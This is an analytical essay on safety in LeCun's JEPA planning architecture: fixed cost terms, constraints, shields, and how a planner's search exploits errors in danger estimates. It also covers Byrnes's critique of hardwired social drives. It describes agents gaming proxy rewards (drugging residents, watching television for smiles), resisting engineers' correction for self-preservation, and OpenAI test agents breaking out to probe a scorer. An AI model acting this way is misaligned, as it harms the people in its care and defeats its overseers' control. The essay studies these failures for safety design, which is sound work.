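Klindt and colleagues also include weighted sums of the embedding's numbers in their list of suitable costs, provided that the weights are "specified in the learned coordinates". A heat term could take this form, but only after the encoder has finished training and someone has found the weights for heat.

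The first theorem makes finding them fairly easy. If the embedding is a rotation of the true variables, heat is exactly a weighted sum of its numbers, so a linear readout is enough. Fitting that readout to an embedding of 100 numbers would take only 100 labelled examples, if the examples were varied enough and the labels had no errors. The theorem also implies that two encoders that meet the conditions for the same world differ only by a rotation. A designer could run both on the same unlabelled images, calculate the rotation, and convert new embeddings into the old coordinates before passing them to the fixed cost.

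The planning theorem concerns only the encoder. Klindt and colleagues do not prove that the world model learns the correct effects of actions, and a heat term that scores imagined states also depends on the world model's predictions.

### The robot-arm test

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. They trained encoders to turn images of the arm into two numbers, then used R² to measure how closely a linear formula could relate those numbers to the joint angles. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the average.

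One set of encoders used angles drawn at random from the same bell curve for both joints. The R² was 0.67 when the two views had little in common (ρ = 0.3) and rose to 0.95 when ρ was 0.9 or more. The other set used the movements of an arm that had already learned to reach targets. The table compares the best result from the random angles with two results from the goal-directed movements.

| Training data | Predicting the embedding from the angles | Predicting the shoulder angle from the embedding | Predicting the wrist angle from the embedding |
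|---|---|---|---|
| Random angles, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Goal-directed, frames 8 steps apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, consecutive frames | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |

The 0.50 is the highest value in its column for any goal-directed data and shows that the embedding was far from a rotation of the angles. A cost designer would care more about the last two columns, because a readout has to predict the physical quantity from the embedding. With frames eight steps apart, a readout for either joint would have been usable but rough. An R² of 0.80 leaves a typical error of about 45% of the angle's spread, compared with 22% for an R² of 0.95. With consecutive frames, the wrist angle could not be read at all.

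Klindt and colleagues tested every encoder on the same randomly drawn poses, which were rare in the training data of the encoders trained on goal-directed movements. This may account for some of the difference, but a danger term has to work in rare situations too.

They recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. This is harmless for a simulated arm, but to collect data on heat, a robot would have to wander freely into dangerous temperatures.

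### Where the conditions fail for drives

The quantities that matter to drives often break the theorem's assumptions. A hot plate's on/off state does not follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and a robot's battery level depends on other variables, such as how far it has travelled and whether it is near a charger. Klindt and colleagues prove that within their general class of worlds, only Gaussian variables give the linear guarantee. They suggest that many useful variables tend towards a Gaussian because they are sums of smaller effects, but they call this an argument, not evidence. They leave open the case of worlds with dependent variables.

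The third theorem allows for imperfect training. If the training error is slightly above its minimum and the spread is slightly uneven, the embedding remains close to a rotation of the true variables. But the proof also assumes Gaussian variables, so the guarantee does not extend to the hot plate.

The embedding may also have too few dimensions. In a test with eight true variables, encoders with fewer than eight outputs kept as many variables as they had room for and recovered the rest poorly, rather than compressing all of them a little. Klindt and colleagues do not know what determines which variables an encoder keeps. If it dropped heat, no readout could recover it.

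### Four ways to connect the cost

LeCun's reason for hardwiring the cost suggests testing any solution by whether the agent's own learning could change the cost of a given physical situation. The solution also has to work on states that have only been predicted during planning.

| Approach | Could learning change the cost of a given situation? | Can it score imagined states? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
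| Freeze the encoder | No | Yes, once someone has found the right direction in the embedding | The agent cannot learn to perceive anything new |
| Use raw sensors | Not for present readings | Only with a learned forecast of the readings | It covers only what a sensor can measure |
| Train a readout, then freeze it and the encoder | No | Yes, but prediction and readout errors combine | Labelled examples, including dangerous ones |
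| Recalibrate the readout after every update | Yes, if the recalibration is poor | Yes, with the same combined errors | A permanent set of labelled examples, and someone to maintain it |

**Freezing the encoder** is already common, as in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. The world model can keep learning afterward, so the agent can still improve its predictions. But if the frozen encoder does not capture the glow of a hot element, more experience will not add it to the representation.

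Freezing the encoder also guarantees only that the same image gets the same embedding. The same physical situation can produce different images, so a change in lighting or paint could alter the embedding of an equally hot plate. Tech Times (2026) reported on a benchmark in which one world model's success at pushing a block fell from about 51% to 12% when the agent's colour changed, and to 6% when the background did. The benchmark tested planning rather than a heat readout, but the results suggest how much an irrelevant change in appearance can matter.

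**Raw sensors** are the most hardwired option. A thermometer's reading does not depend on the encoder, and a fixed formula can turn it into a cost for as long as the thermometer works. But the thermometer cannot measure future temperatures, so the planner still needs the minimal module's body model to predict them. That model takes the embedding as an input, so a designer would have to retrain it whenever the encoder changed. The thermometer makes this easier by supplying new training data every time the robot moves.

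The classifier in Byrnes's post also doesn't depend on the encoder. People label video frames, a network learns to predict their labels, and the designer freezes the network inside the intrinsic cost. It would still work on camera images if the encoder changed, but a JEPA never generates future frames, so the classifier couldn't score imagined states.

LeCun's critic could avoid this problem because it works from embeddings. The fixed cost would then score only what had already happened, and the learned critic would evaluate every plan, so the planner would never use the fixed cost directly.

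**A frozen readout** works on the embedding itself, so it can score predictions. Kim and colleagues, for example, froze a JEPA and trained readouts on physical measurements. When a commenter suggested extracting embeddings from a video model and training a simple classifier on a modest number of labelled clips, Byrnes agreed that this was well-known practice and said the hard unsolved problems were elsewhere.

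The encoder has to be frozen along with the readout, or the readout will fail in the same way as the heat term. The readout is also "hardwired" only in a weaker sense, because a designer sets the threshold but the labelled examples determine what counts as heat. Learning has stopped, so the agent cannot alter the readout, but any mistakes in it are permanent.

**Recalibration** allows the encoder to go on learning. In the heat example, the designer could keep two pictures whose temperatures are known, with heat values of 0.9 and 0.1. After retraining, their embeddings are (−0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The readout needs weights w₁ and w₂ such that

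−0.2w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 0.9

0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.1

The solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so heat is now the second number. The fixed formula max(0, heat − 0.5) again gives the hot plate a cost of 0.4.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) provides some evidence that a system can keep information readable while its location changes. Wilam followed a language model for code through two trillion tokens of training and recorded which 5% of its neurons responded most to each of 169 elements of Python, such as the word "for". These sets of neurons kept changing throughout training. Where he could compare them, only 14% of the neurons in the early sets were still there at the end, and removing the early sets did no more detectable damage than removing random ones. Yet linear readouts at three points in training identified the elements with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%.

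A fixed cost that relied on the early neurons would have lost most of its input. The model was not a JEPA, and Wilam studied neurons inside the network instead of an embedding that a planner uses, so the rate of change could be quite different in a robot. The neurons changed more slowly in a final phase when the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time, so he could not tell which caused the slowdown. If the learning rate was the cause, a designer could recalibrate less often by lowering the encoder's learning rate.

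Recalibration breaks LeCun's rule as he wrote it, because he excluded external modifications as well as learning. It could still serve the rule's purpose if the formula, the labelled pictures and the fitting procedure all stayed the same. But two pictures are enough for recalibration only when the new space is a rotation of the old one. If retraining has distorted the space, the readout may fit every picture in the calibration set and still be wrong about a hot plate that looks different from those pictures. A person would have to label more pictures for the set as the robot encountered new things.

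## Would a built-in safety term hold against a planner that searches for low cost?

Suppose a designer has connected a danger term to the embedding, and later training of the encoder doesn't disturb it. The term may estimate danger well for typical plans and still fail in use, because the planner compares hundreds of candidates and carries out the one with the lowest cost, which isn't a typical plan. Whether the robot stays safe depends on how the planner uses the danger estimate and on how wrong the estimate is for that plan.

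### Penalties, constraints and checks

Let p be a candidate plan, J(p) its task cost (such as the distance to a goal image), and G(p) its predicted danger. A designer can build safety into the choice of plan in three ways.

| Method | Rule | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Choose the plan with the lowest J(p) + u × G(p) | The plan has the lowest total of those compared; its danger has no upper limit |
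| Hard constraint | Choose the plan with the lowest J(p) among those with G(p) ≤ L | The plan's predicted danger is at most L; if no candidate qualifies, there is no plan |
| Overruling check | Carry out the chosen plan if Check(p) = 1, otherwise a backup action | Everything the robot does has passed the check or is the backup |

With a penalty, the planner accepts a more dangerous plan whenever that plan lowers task cost by more than u times the extra danger, which is why the arm in the hot-plate example went over the plate when the weight was low. A large enough weight can work like a constraint. If no two plans differed by more than 10 in task cost, and every violation added at least 1 to G, a weight of 11 would rule out violations whenever a safe candidate existed. But goal distances have no natural upper limit, since their size depends on the encoder and the task.

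A hard constraint stops the planner from trading safety for a lower cost elsewhere, but it relies on the same prediction as a penalty. Zhong and colleagues argue that no finite penalty can stop a badly calibrated model from ranking an unsafe plan first. An infinite penalty on the same estimate wouldn't stop it either, because if the model fails to predict a collision, the plan incurs no penalty and satisfies the constraint. Their shield helps because it calculates the space the robot will sweep through using the robot's known dimensions and a map of its surroundings, with no learned parameters, instead of relying on the model's estimate.

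An overruling check placed just before the motors can also cover actions that no planner has scored, such as the habits of LeCun's Mode-1.

### What the configurator can change

LeCun's design keeps the guardrail terms fixed but lets the configurator lower their weights, which reduces the penalty for violations. Setting a minimum for each guardrail weight would not solve the problem, because the configurator could still raise the weight of the task cost.

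Suppose a plan that breaks a guardrail lowers task cost by 2 units and raises guardrail cost by 1 unit. With a task weight of 1 and a guardrail weight of 5, the violation subtracts 2 from the total cost and adds 5, so the planner rejects it. If the configurator raises the task weight to 3, the violation subtracts 6 and still adds 5, so the planner accepts it. The planner's choice depends only on the ratio of the weights, so a designer would have to limit the task weight as well.

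If the configurator's training rewarded completed tasks, it would tend to learn to lower any guardrail weight that prevented the agent from completing them. Freezing every weight isn't a good solution, because a kitchen robot has to be less averse to sharp tools when it chops vegetables. A designer could let the configurator adjust the weights on hunger, curiosity and the aversion to tools, and make the guardrails constraints instead of terms in the sum.

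The configurator might still weaken a constraint indirectly. In Meta AI's preview of the design, the configurator also prepares the perception module and the world model for each task. If it set up perception to follow a cup and ignore everything else, the embedding might omit a hot plate, and a heat constraint could not respond to it. A check with its own sensors would not have this weakness.

### How search exploits errors

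Suppose a planner compares 800 plans that are all equally dangerous, with a true danger of 5 on some scale. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, it picks the one whose estimate understates the danger most. For 800 independent errors drawn from a bell curve, the largest understatement averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the chosen plan has an estimated danger of about 1.8, although its true danger is 5.

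A hard constraint has the same problem. With a limit of 2, a single plan passes by mistake about once in 740 tries, because its error must make it look safer by at least 3 standard deviations. The chance that at least one plan passes by mistake is about 66% among 800 plans and about 2% among 16, the larger of the two numbers of plans that Zhong and colleagues used.

The calculation assumes that

- the errors are independent of one another;
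- they follow the same bell curve, centred on zero;
- the plans are equally dangerous;
- the planner chooses by estimated danger alone.

Real planners break all of these assumptions to some degree. Candidate plans start from the same state and use the same world model, so their errors overlap. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average underestimate of the chosen plan's danger would fall from 3.2 to about 1.0. But the shared part of the error would remain, and a model that had never learned about hot plates would underestimate the danger of every plan that crossed one. If the plans' true dangers varied as much as the errors did, about half of the chosen plan's apparent safety would be real. The problem would be worse if extreme errors were more common than under a bell curve. A planner that follows gradients could also make it worse, since it can move directly towards inputs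 on which the estimate is wrong.

Raising the penalty weight does not remove the bias, because the planner then selects more strongly both for safer plans and for errors that make plans look safer. A second estimate of danger helps more if its errors are independent of the first estimate's and the planner did not use it to choose the plan. This protection weakens if the planner keeps submitting new plans until one passes, because the check then becomes part of the search. One step in Zhong and colleagues' fallback procedure generates more candidates when the shield has rejected them all, which is reasonable only if the shield's errors are small.

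In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. They trace errors through six stages, from data collection to the feedback that updates the model. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so its world model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in carrying out the action then leaves too little time to stop. They conclude that accurate prediction alone does not show that a system is safe.

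### JEPA-Shield

The strongest results for a safety check on a JEPA planner come from JEPA-Shield, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026. It parks simulated vehicles using images from an overhead camera. Kim and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on recorded manoeuvres, froze it, and added two readouts. One predicts the vehicle's position and heading at each step of an imagined plan. The other marks the areas in the current image that the vehicle must not enter, and was trained with a heavier penalty for missed hazards than for false alarms.

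The motion readout makes mistakes, so the team measured how large they could be. They used split conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on past cases into a margin for new ones:

1. They set aside 1,000 recorded manoeuvres that had played no part in training, predicted the vehicle's path in each, and compared it with the real path.
2. They divided each error in position or heading by the largest such error seen in training at the same step. The largest result for a manoeuvre became its score.
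3. They sorted the scores and took the 951st smallest, q.
4. Around each new predicted path, they drew a "tube" that allows for errors up to q times the training maximum at every step.

If a new manoeuvre comes from the same source as the 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking. The chance that the score is at most q is therefore at least 951/1,001, or 95%, and in that case the vehicle stays inside the tube for the whole plan. This holds even if the readout is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve, but a poor readout produces a wide tube.

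The shield requires every position in the tube to be safe, not just the predicted one. This matters most for a tractor with a trailer, because a small uncertainty in the angle between them greatly enlarges the area the trailer might occupy.

The backup plan is to stop. The shield goes through a candidate plan in steps of 0.2 seconds and checks whether the vehicle could still brake safely after each one. At the first step that fails, it replaces the rest of the plan with the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The planner then combines the candidates into a weighted average, which may be unsafe even if each candidate is safe. For example, the average of a path to the left of a pillar and a path to the right can run into the pillar. The shield therefore checks the final plan too.

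Kim and colleagues ran 96 trials in each of three settings: a car, a tractor-trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. A trial was unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, for the tractor-trailer, jackknifed. The table gives percentages of trials for the three settings in that order. The last column includes only settings for which they report a figure or for which it can be derived from the other figures.

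| System | Car parked | Tractor-trailer parked | Photorealistic car parked | Unsafe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| JEPA-Shield without the error margin | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 | Some in the first two settings |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 | 34.4 for the tractor-trailer |
| LeWorldModel with a penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 36.5, 41.7, 12.5 |
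| LeWorldModel with a goal image | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Not stated |
| DINO-WM with a goal image | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | Not stated |
| Diffusion Policy, trained by imitation | 9.4 | 0 | 30.2 | Not stated |
| GR00T, a pretrained robot policy fine-tuned for parking | 15.6 | 3.1 | Not tested | 77.1 for the car, 26 for the tractor-trailer |

The penalty did badly even though Kim and colleagues made it large. However, that system also differed from JEPA-Shield in predicting a single clearance value instead of the vehicle's motion and the surrounding hazards. The comparison with and without the shield is fairer. For the tractor-trailer, adding the shield and its error margin cut unsafe trials from 34.4% to zero and raised the success rate by about 22 points. Avoiding unsafe states also helped the vehicle succeed in this task, since a jackknifed trailer can't park.

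With no violations in 288 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. The formal guarantee is weaker than the results. It covers only a single plan carried out to the end without replanning, and only at the 0.2-second marks, but the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds. One successful tractor-trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or 127 steps. If each step carried an independent 5% risk of an accident, the chance of finishing it safely would be about 0.15%. The real risk is probably much lower, because leaving the tube does not usually mean hitting something and the vehicle carries out only the first and most predictable step of each plan.

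The 95% figure also depends on the chosen plan resembling the 1,000 recorded manoeuvres. Experts and automatic controllers produced those manoeuvres, whereas the tractor-trailer planner examines 3,840 candidates before each step and may favour plans that errors make look better than they are. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once, and that using it for the selected plan requires an extra assumption. The guarantee also doesn't account for errors in the map of unsafe areas, and the method assumes that obstacles stay still while the vehicle carries out its plan, so it doesn't cover a moving pedestrian.

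### Learning when failure becomes unavoidable

JEPA-Shield works with hazards that geometry can describe. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tried to prevent failures that are easy to recognise but hard to write as formulas, such as spilling an open bag of sweets. They trained a classifier on embeddings of images labelled safe or failed. Given an embedding z, the classifier outputs ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

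Recognising a spill is not enough, because by then it is too late. The team therefore trained a second network, V, to satisfy

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the embedding that the world model predicts after an action. V is the lowest safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as carefully as it can from now on. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable. When the robot is about to act, the filter applies the rule

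carry out the task action if V(z′) > ε, otherwise carry out the safest action

with a small positive ε as a margin. In one simulated sequence, a robot arm disturbed two blocks and V became negative at step 14. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

This division is close to LeCun's. The classifier evaluates the present state, as the intrinsic cost does, and V predicts future failures, as the trainable critic does. But V keeps the worst value along the trajectory instead of the sum, so a long stretch of safe behaviour can't compensate for one failure. The filter also overrides the task action instead of being weighed against it in a sum.

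In the simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A policy trained with a penalty for knocking them over still did it in 36% of 50 trials, even after the researchers had tried different weights for the penalty. With the filter, the rate was 20%, and the arm completed the task safely in 80% of trials instead of 64%. A rival filter that estimated the risk of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. When the researchers lowered the permitted risk from 0.1 to 0.05, violations fell only from 28% to 22%, but unfinished trials rose from 4% to 70%.

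The experiment with sweets used DINO-WM and a real robot arm. The data consisted of 1,300 recorded sequences, including 150 deliberate demonstrations of spilling, with failures labelled by hand. A policy that had learned a bad way to lift the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only a single sweet fell out. The filter could also override a person operating the arm by remote control, so it did not depend on how the task action was chosen.

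The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder treated the new bags as similar to familiar ones, but the world model mispredicted how they would move. In another test, they left right turns out of a simulated car's training data. The filter then treated states as unsafe if the only escape was to turn right, so not knowing what the car could do made it too cautious, rather than too permissive as it was with the M&M's.

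### "Safe by construction"

LeCun claimed in 2024 that guardrails make AI systems safe by construction. This is true of a hard constraint in a narrow sense, because a planner that excludes every plan above a danger limit will return one whose predicted danger is within it. It is not true of the weighted sum in his 2022 equations. Even with a hard constraint, the robot is physically safe only if the guardrails cover the hazard, the embedding contains the relevant information, the world model predicts the consequences correctly, and the safety margin allows for the tendency of search to favor plans whose danger the model underestimates.

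LeCun recognised part of this difficulty in his 2024 slides, which list planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain as unsolved problems. The slides also mention planning for the worst case as an option, and JEPA-Shield's tube is one way to do that for errors in predicted motion.

His broader argument, that safety should come from the design and not from fine-tuning, has more support. The fine-tuned GR00T policy parked the car in every trial that repeated one of its training episodes, but was unsafe in 77.1% of trials in new scenarios. JEPA-Shield checked each plan against the current scene and had no violations in the same new scenarios. GR00T had learned to imitate manoeuvres rather than obey explicit safety rules, so these results don't show that all fine-tuning would fail.

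Zhong and colleagues' simulation gives a rough idea of how much a fixed check can contribute. Without any safety method, the robot collided with something in 18% of episodes. Ranking plans by learned estimates of progress and risk reduced this to 9%, the shield alone to 4%, and the two together to 3%. The shield alone barely raised task success, from 54% to 55%, and left the robot stuck more often. Most of the full system's gain in success came from the ranking. A learned cost seems useful for finding good plans among those a fixed check allows, which is a more modest role than LeCun gives his guardrails.

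### Hazards nobody listed

In each of these systems, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a failure.

| System | Hazards covered | How the researchers specified them |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | Collision, leaving the permitted area, jackknifing | Geometric rules, plus maps of unsafe areas from the simulator |
| Latent safety filter | Hitting an obstacle, toppling blocks, spilling sweets | Labels from the simulator or by hand, a separate classifier for each task |
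| Zhong and colleagues' shield | Collision with surroundings or itself, excessive joint angles or speeds, instability, steep ground, inability to stop, forbidden areas | Fixed checks based on the robot's specifications and a map |

None of these systems has a term for heat. The latent safety filter could probably learn one from labelled examples, but JEPA-Shield would let a vehicle park over a patch of burning oil if its map did not mark the fire as unsafe.

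A designer might penalise plans with uncertain outcomes to cover unlisted hazards, as Zhong and colleagues do in their ranking. The penalty would help with a strange object that the world model couldn't predict, but not with a familiar danger whose harmful effects were missing from the training data. If many recordings showed an arm passing over a hot plate, and none included its temperature or any visible damage, the model could predict the next image with no uncertainty. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between information sufficient for a task and information sufficient for safety. For example, two situations can be equivalent for moving a cup but differ in whether the arm will burn.

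Stopping is another general precaution, because it often limits harm from unforeseen causes. But the robot needs some reason to stop, and stopping isn't always safe. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

The remaining approach is to add hazards as people discover them. Someone has to notice the harm, collect and label examples, and update the classifier and the network that predicts unavoidable failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that their method requires recalculating V for every added constraint, and that the world model needs some unsafe data to predict unsafe outcomes. They could spill sweets 150 times without serious harm. A team that wanted to prevent burns or electrical fires would need simulations, records of past accidents, or tests on objects it was willing to destroy.

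Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model, such as one that describes images in words, might do the labelling instead of a person. This could cover many more hazards than a team could list by hand. The robot's safety would then depend on what that model labelled as harm, including harms that depend on what the people nearby value. If it labelled a spilled drink as a failure but not a torn letter, the filter would learn to stop the robot from spilling the drink but not from tearing the letter.

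## Can concern for people be hardwired?

LeCun's list of drives includes pleasure at the joy of nearby humans and displeasure at their pain. No instrument measures joy the way a gauge measures battery charge, so a term for joy has to infer what people feel from how they look, sound and behave. The term also has to do this for states that the planner has only predicted.

With n people in the scene, the simplest formula would be

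IC(s) = w₁ × (pain₁ + … + painₙ) − w₂ × (joy₁ + … + joyₙ)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and each painᵢ and joyᵢ is a readout from the predicted embedding s. The difficulty lies in building the readouts, and even perfect ones would leave problems. A vaccination hurts, so a planner that looked a few seconds ahead would try to prevent it. If the sum covered only people in view, a robot on a hospital ward could bring the pain term to zero by leaving. A designer could have the world model keep track of people out of sight and let the trainable critic estimate later effects, but would still have to decide whose feelings count, and by how much.

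### Why the other drives do not produce kindness

Steven Byrnes's post on LeCun's paper starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent with almost any goal has reasons to keep running, gain resources and stop others from changing its goals, a pattern AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. If a robot has a drive to keep its battery charged and predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by charming them into doing so, and lower it further by arranging to recharge without anyone's permission. A robot that avoids pain has a similar reason to gain control over people who might damage it, and a curious one has a reason to escape people who give it nothing new to do.

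None of these drives has a term that changes when a person is hurt. A robot with only a battery drive would unplug a patient's ventilator if using that socket got it charged a minute sooner.

Byrnes considers two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to delete the self-regarding drives, but the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. The second is to treat the machine well, since humans also feel hunger and pain and often make excellent colleagues. Byrnes replies that most humans also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath gets hungry too, and may be pleasant for as long as it is useful. If a designer wants the machine to stay kind when kindness is no longer useful to it, they have to build in a drive for kindness.

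The argument depends on how capable the agent is. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead can't scheme to control its electricity supply, but Byrnes is writing about the powerful agents that LeCun's design is meant to lead to.

### A frozen detector of human feelings

LeCun gives the social drives only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, a robot records video while it moves about, and paid raters score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions:

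- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is it in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

A weighted average combines the answers, with a negative weight on pain. A network learns to predict this average from video. The engineer then freezes this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and puts it into the intrinsic cost.

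Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, where they are delirious with pleasure and thank the AI for leaving the drip on. The scene would probably score highest on interaction, joy, company and praise, and lowest on pain. He thinks some failure of this kind is likely, though he doesn't claim that the AI would necessarily set out to do this, since people who know that heroin feels good mostly avoid it.

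LeCun's module would read embeddings instead of video frames, which might make the detector more reliable on unfamiliar scenes. Byrnes accepts this but argues that embeddings create a new labeling problem. Suppose someone is physically comfortable but very upset. If the embedding depends on which of these the AI is attending to, the same scene may need a good label in one case and a bad label in the other. A rater would then have to understand the AI's internal state to choose the right label.

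### What a reward for smiles favours

Smiles are easier to detect than joy, so an engineer might start with them. Let the term give each visible face a smile score between 0 and 1, and let the planner maximise the total over all faces and all predicted steps. A care robot is with a resident who has lost her hearing aid. It can

- search for the hearing aid, which takes six steps out of her sight and then earns a real smile of 0.7 at every step;
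- stay and clown about, for a polite smile of 0.5 at every step;
- give her a euphoric drug, which takes one step and then produces a smile of 1 at every step;
- turn its camera to a television, where eight people in a studio audience are laughing at 0.9 each.

| Plan | Total over 10 steps | Total over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hearing aid | 2.8 | 23.8 |
| Clown about | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Give the drug | 9.0 | 39.0 |
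| Watch the television | 72.0 | 288.0 |

The robot watches television. Looking further ahead corrects one mistake, because finding the hearing aid scores better than clowning after 21 steps. But the drug and the television still score better than finding the hearing aid, by a margin that grows with every step.

The engineer could require faces to have depth, which would rule out the television, and could forbid the robot to give drugs. Planning over 40 steps, the robot would then look for the hearing aid. But each correction removes one plan and the term still measures smiles, so the robot would still have a reason to hide a letter with bad news, or to keep a cheerful resident in the room when she wanted to leave.

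Replacing smiles with a trained estimate of joy would help with polite smiles, but the estimate could still be wrong about situations the raters never saw. Byrnes describes an AI that gets a good score from films of happy people and begins to make its own. While editing, it finds that certain strange textures raise the score much further because of errors in the frozen network. Similarly, the critic learned to predict the intrinsic cost from past experience, so it may badly misjudge a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. In both cases the agent's own search finds the errors, much as a planner comparing many plans favours those whose danger it underestimates. Byrnes considers penalising unfamiliar plans, but the obvious ways of doing so would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

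Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the letter of its objective but misses its purpose. A recent incident is an imperfect example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Attacking an outside company did not serve the test's purpose, which was to measure what the agents could do inside a closed environment. The example is imperfect because learning how a scorer works is not the same as fooling it. The agents were also built on language models and had no JEPA planner or frozen joy detector.

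### Freezing the detector or updating it

An engineer who found the television problem could label some new frames and retrain the detector. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a dilemma this creates. If the detector keeps learning from new labels, the agent keeps having chances to create situations that earn good labels for bad reasons. For example, a rater who sees a contented resident may not know about the drug. If the detector stops learning, what it learned gradually becomes outdated as the world and the agent's understanding of it change.

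Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no third one. The immutability that LeCun demands amounts to choosing the second.

Byrnes describes the unsolved problem as writing an intrinsic cost and choosing a training environment that together give strong reason to expect an agent that is controllable or cares about people. The agent must also be capable enough to do difficult work, such as scientific research at a human level, which rules out a machine that is harmless only because it can do very little. He thinks a solution is probably possible because something in most human brains produces kindness. But he calls this argument decent, not airtight, since kindness might depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed.

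### LeCun's answer: correct the objective step by step

LeCun expects designers to improve objectives by trial and error, as societies do with laws. According to Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take control.

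This is a good answer for the robots that exist now. A robot that stares at a television harms nobody, its owner will notice within minutes, and the engineer can change the cost term the same day. Many such corrections could produce a useful care robot even if nobody has defined joy. Byrnes's examples give little reason to doubt this, because they involve agents that can deceive people or invent technology.

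Byrnes's steps imply that the method becomes less reliable as agents improve. Someone has to notice a failure before it can be corrected, and a drive for smiles rewards plans that keep people from complaining. The agent also has to allow the correction, and an agent that predicts an engineer will take away its best source of low cost has a reason to prevent it. Under LeCun's rule against external modification, the engineer has no approved way to change the drive in a running agent, and would have to shut down that version and build another. Byrnes adds that an unreliable detector is hard to repair even when the engineer can reproduce the failure on their own computer, because nobody knows how to make a network robust against every misleading input.

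LeCun's comparisons with jets and laws do not quite fit. A jet does not search for conditions in which its safety tests give the wrong result. People do look for loopholes in laws, but judges can interpret a law by its purpose, while a planner minimises whatever number the function returns. Legislatures can also rely on most people already caring to some extent about others, whereas the designers of an intrinsic cost still have to build that concern into the agent.

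So the disagreement depends largely on whether designers will learn enough from failures in weak agents before strong agents arrive. If progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, they may. Byrnes worries that if researchers leave the drives for last, they could publish instructions for building capable agents that are indifferent to people. JEPA research has followed roughly that order so far, but its planners are still far less capable than the agents he worries about, so there is time to change the order.

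### LeCun's answer: blame the sandbox

Discussing the Hugging Face attack in an interview with Fortune, LeCun blamed poor human oversight and system design for such incidents, which he considers totally preventable (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He thought the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were leaky and badly designed.

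He is probably right about the sandbox. Without a route to the internet, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face, whatever they were pursuing. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher also named the laboratories' weak grasp of cybersecurity as a main source of danger. Good containment has the advantage of working without anyone having to specify kindness.

But containment is much less useful for the agents in LeCun's proposal. A care robot has to touch people, talk to them and move around their homes, so it can't do its job inside a sandbox. A shield can keep the robot from colliding with residents, but it has no rule against lying to them.

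LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked is also a strange defence of objective-driven AI. If they followed their instructions exactly, the instructions failed to express what OpenAI wanted, and Byrnes expects a badly written intrinsic cost to fail in the same way. If they did something nobody had asked for, LeCun's description is wrong. LeCun can fairly hold the designers responsible in either case, and Byrnes would hardly object, since he is asking what those designers should have written.

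### Leventov's modified H-JEPA

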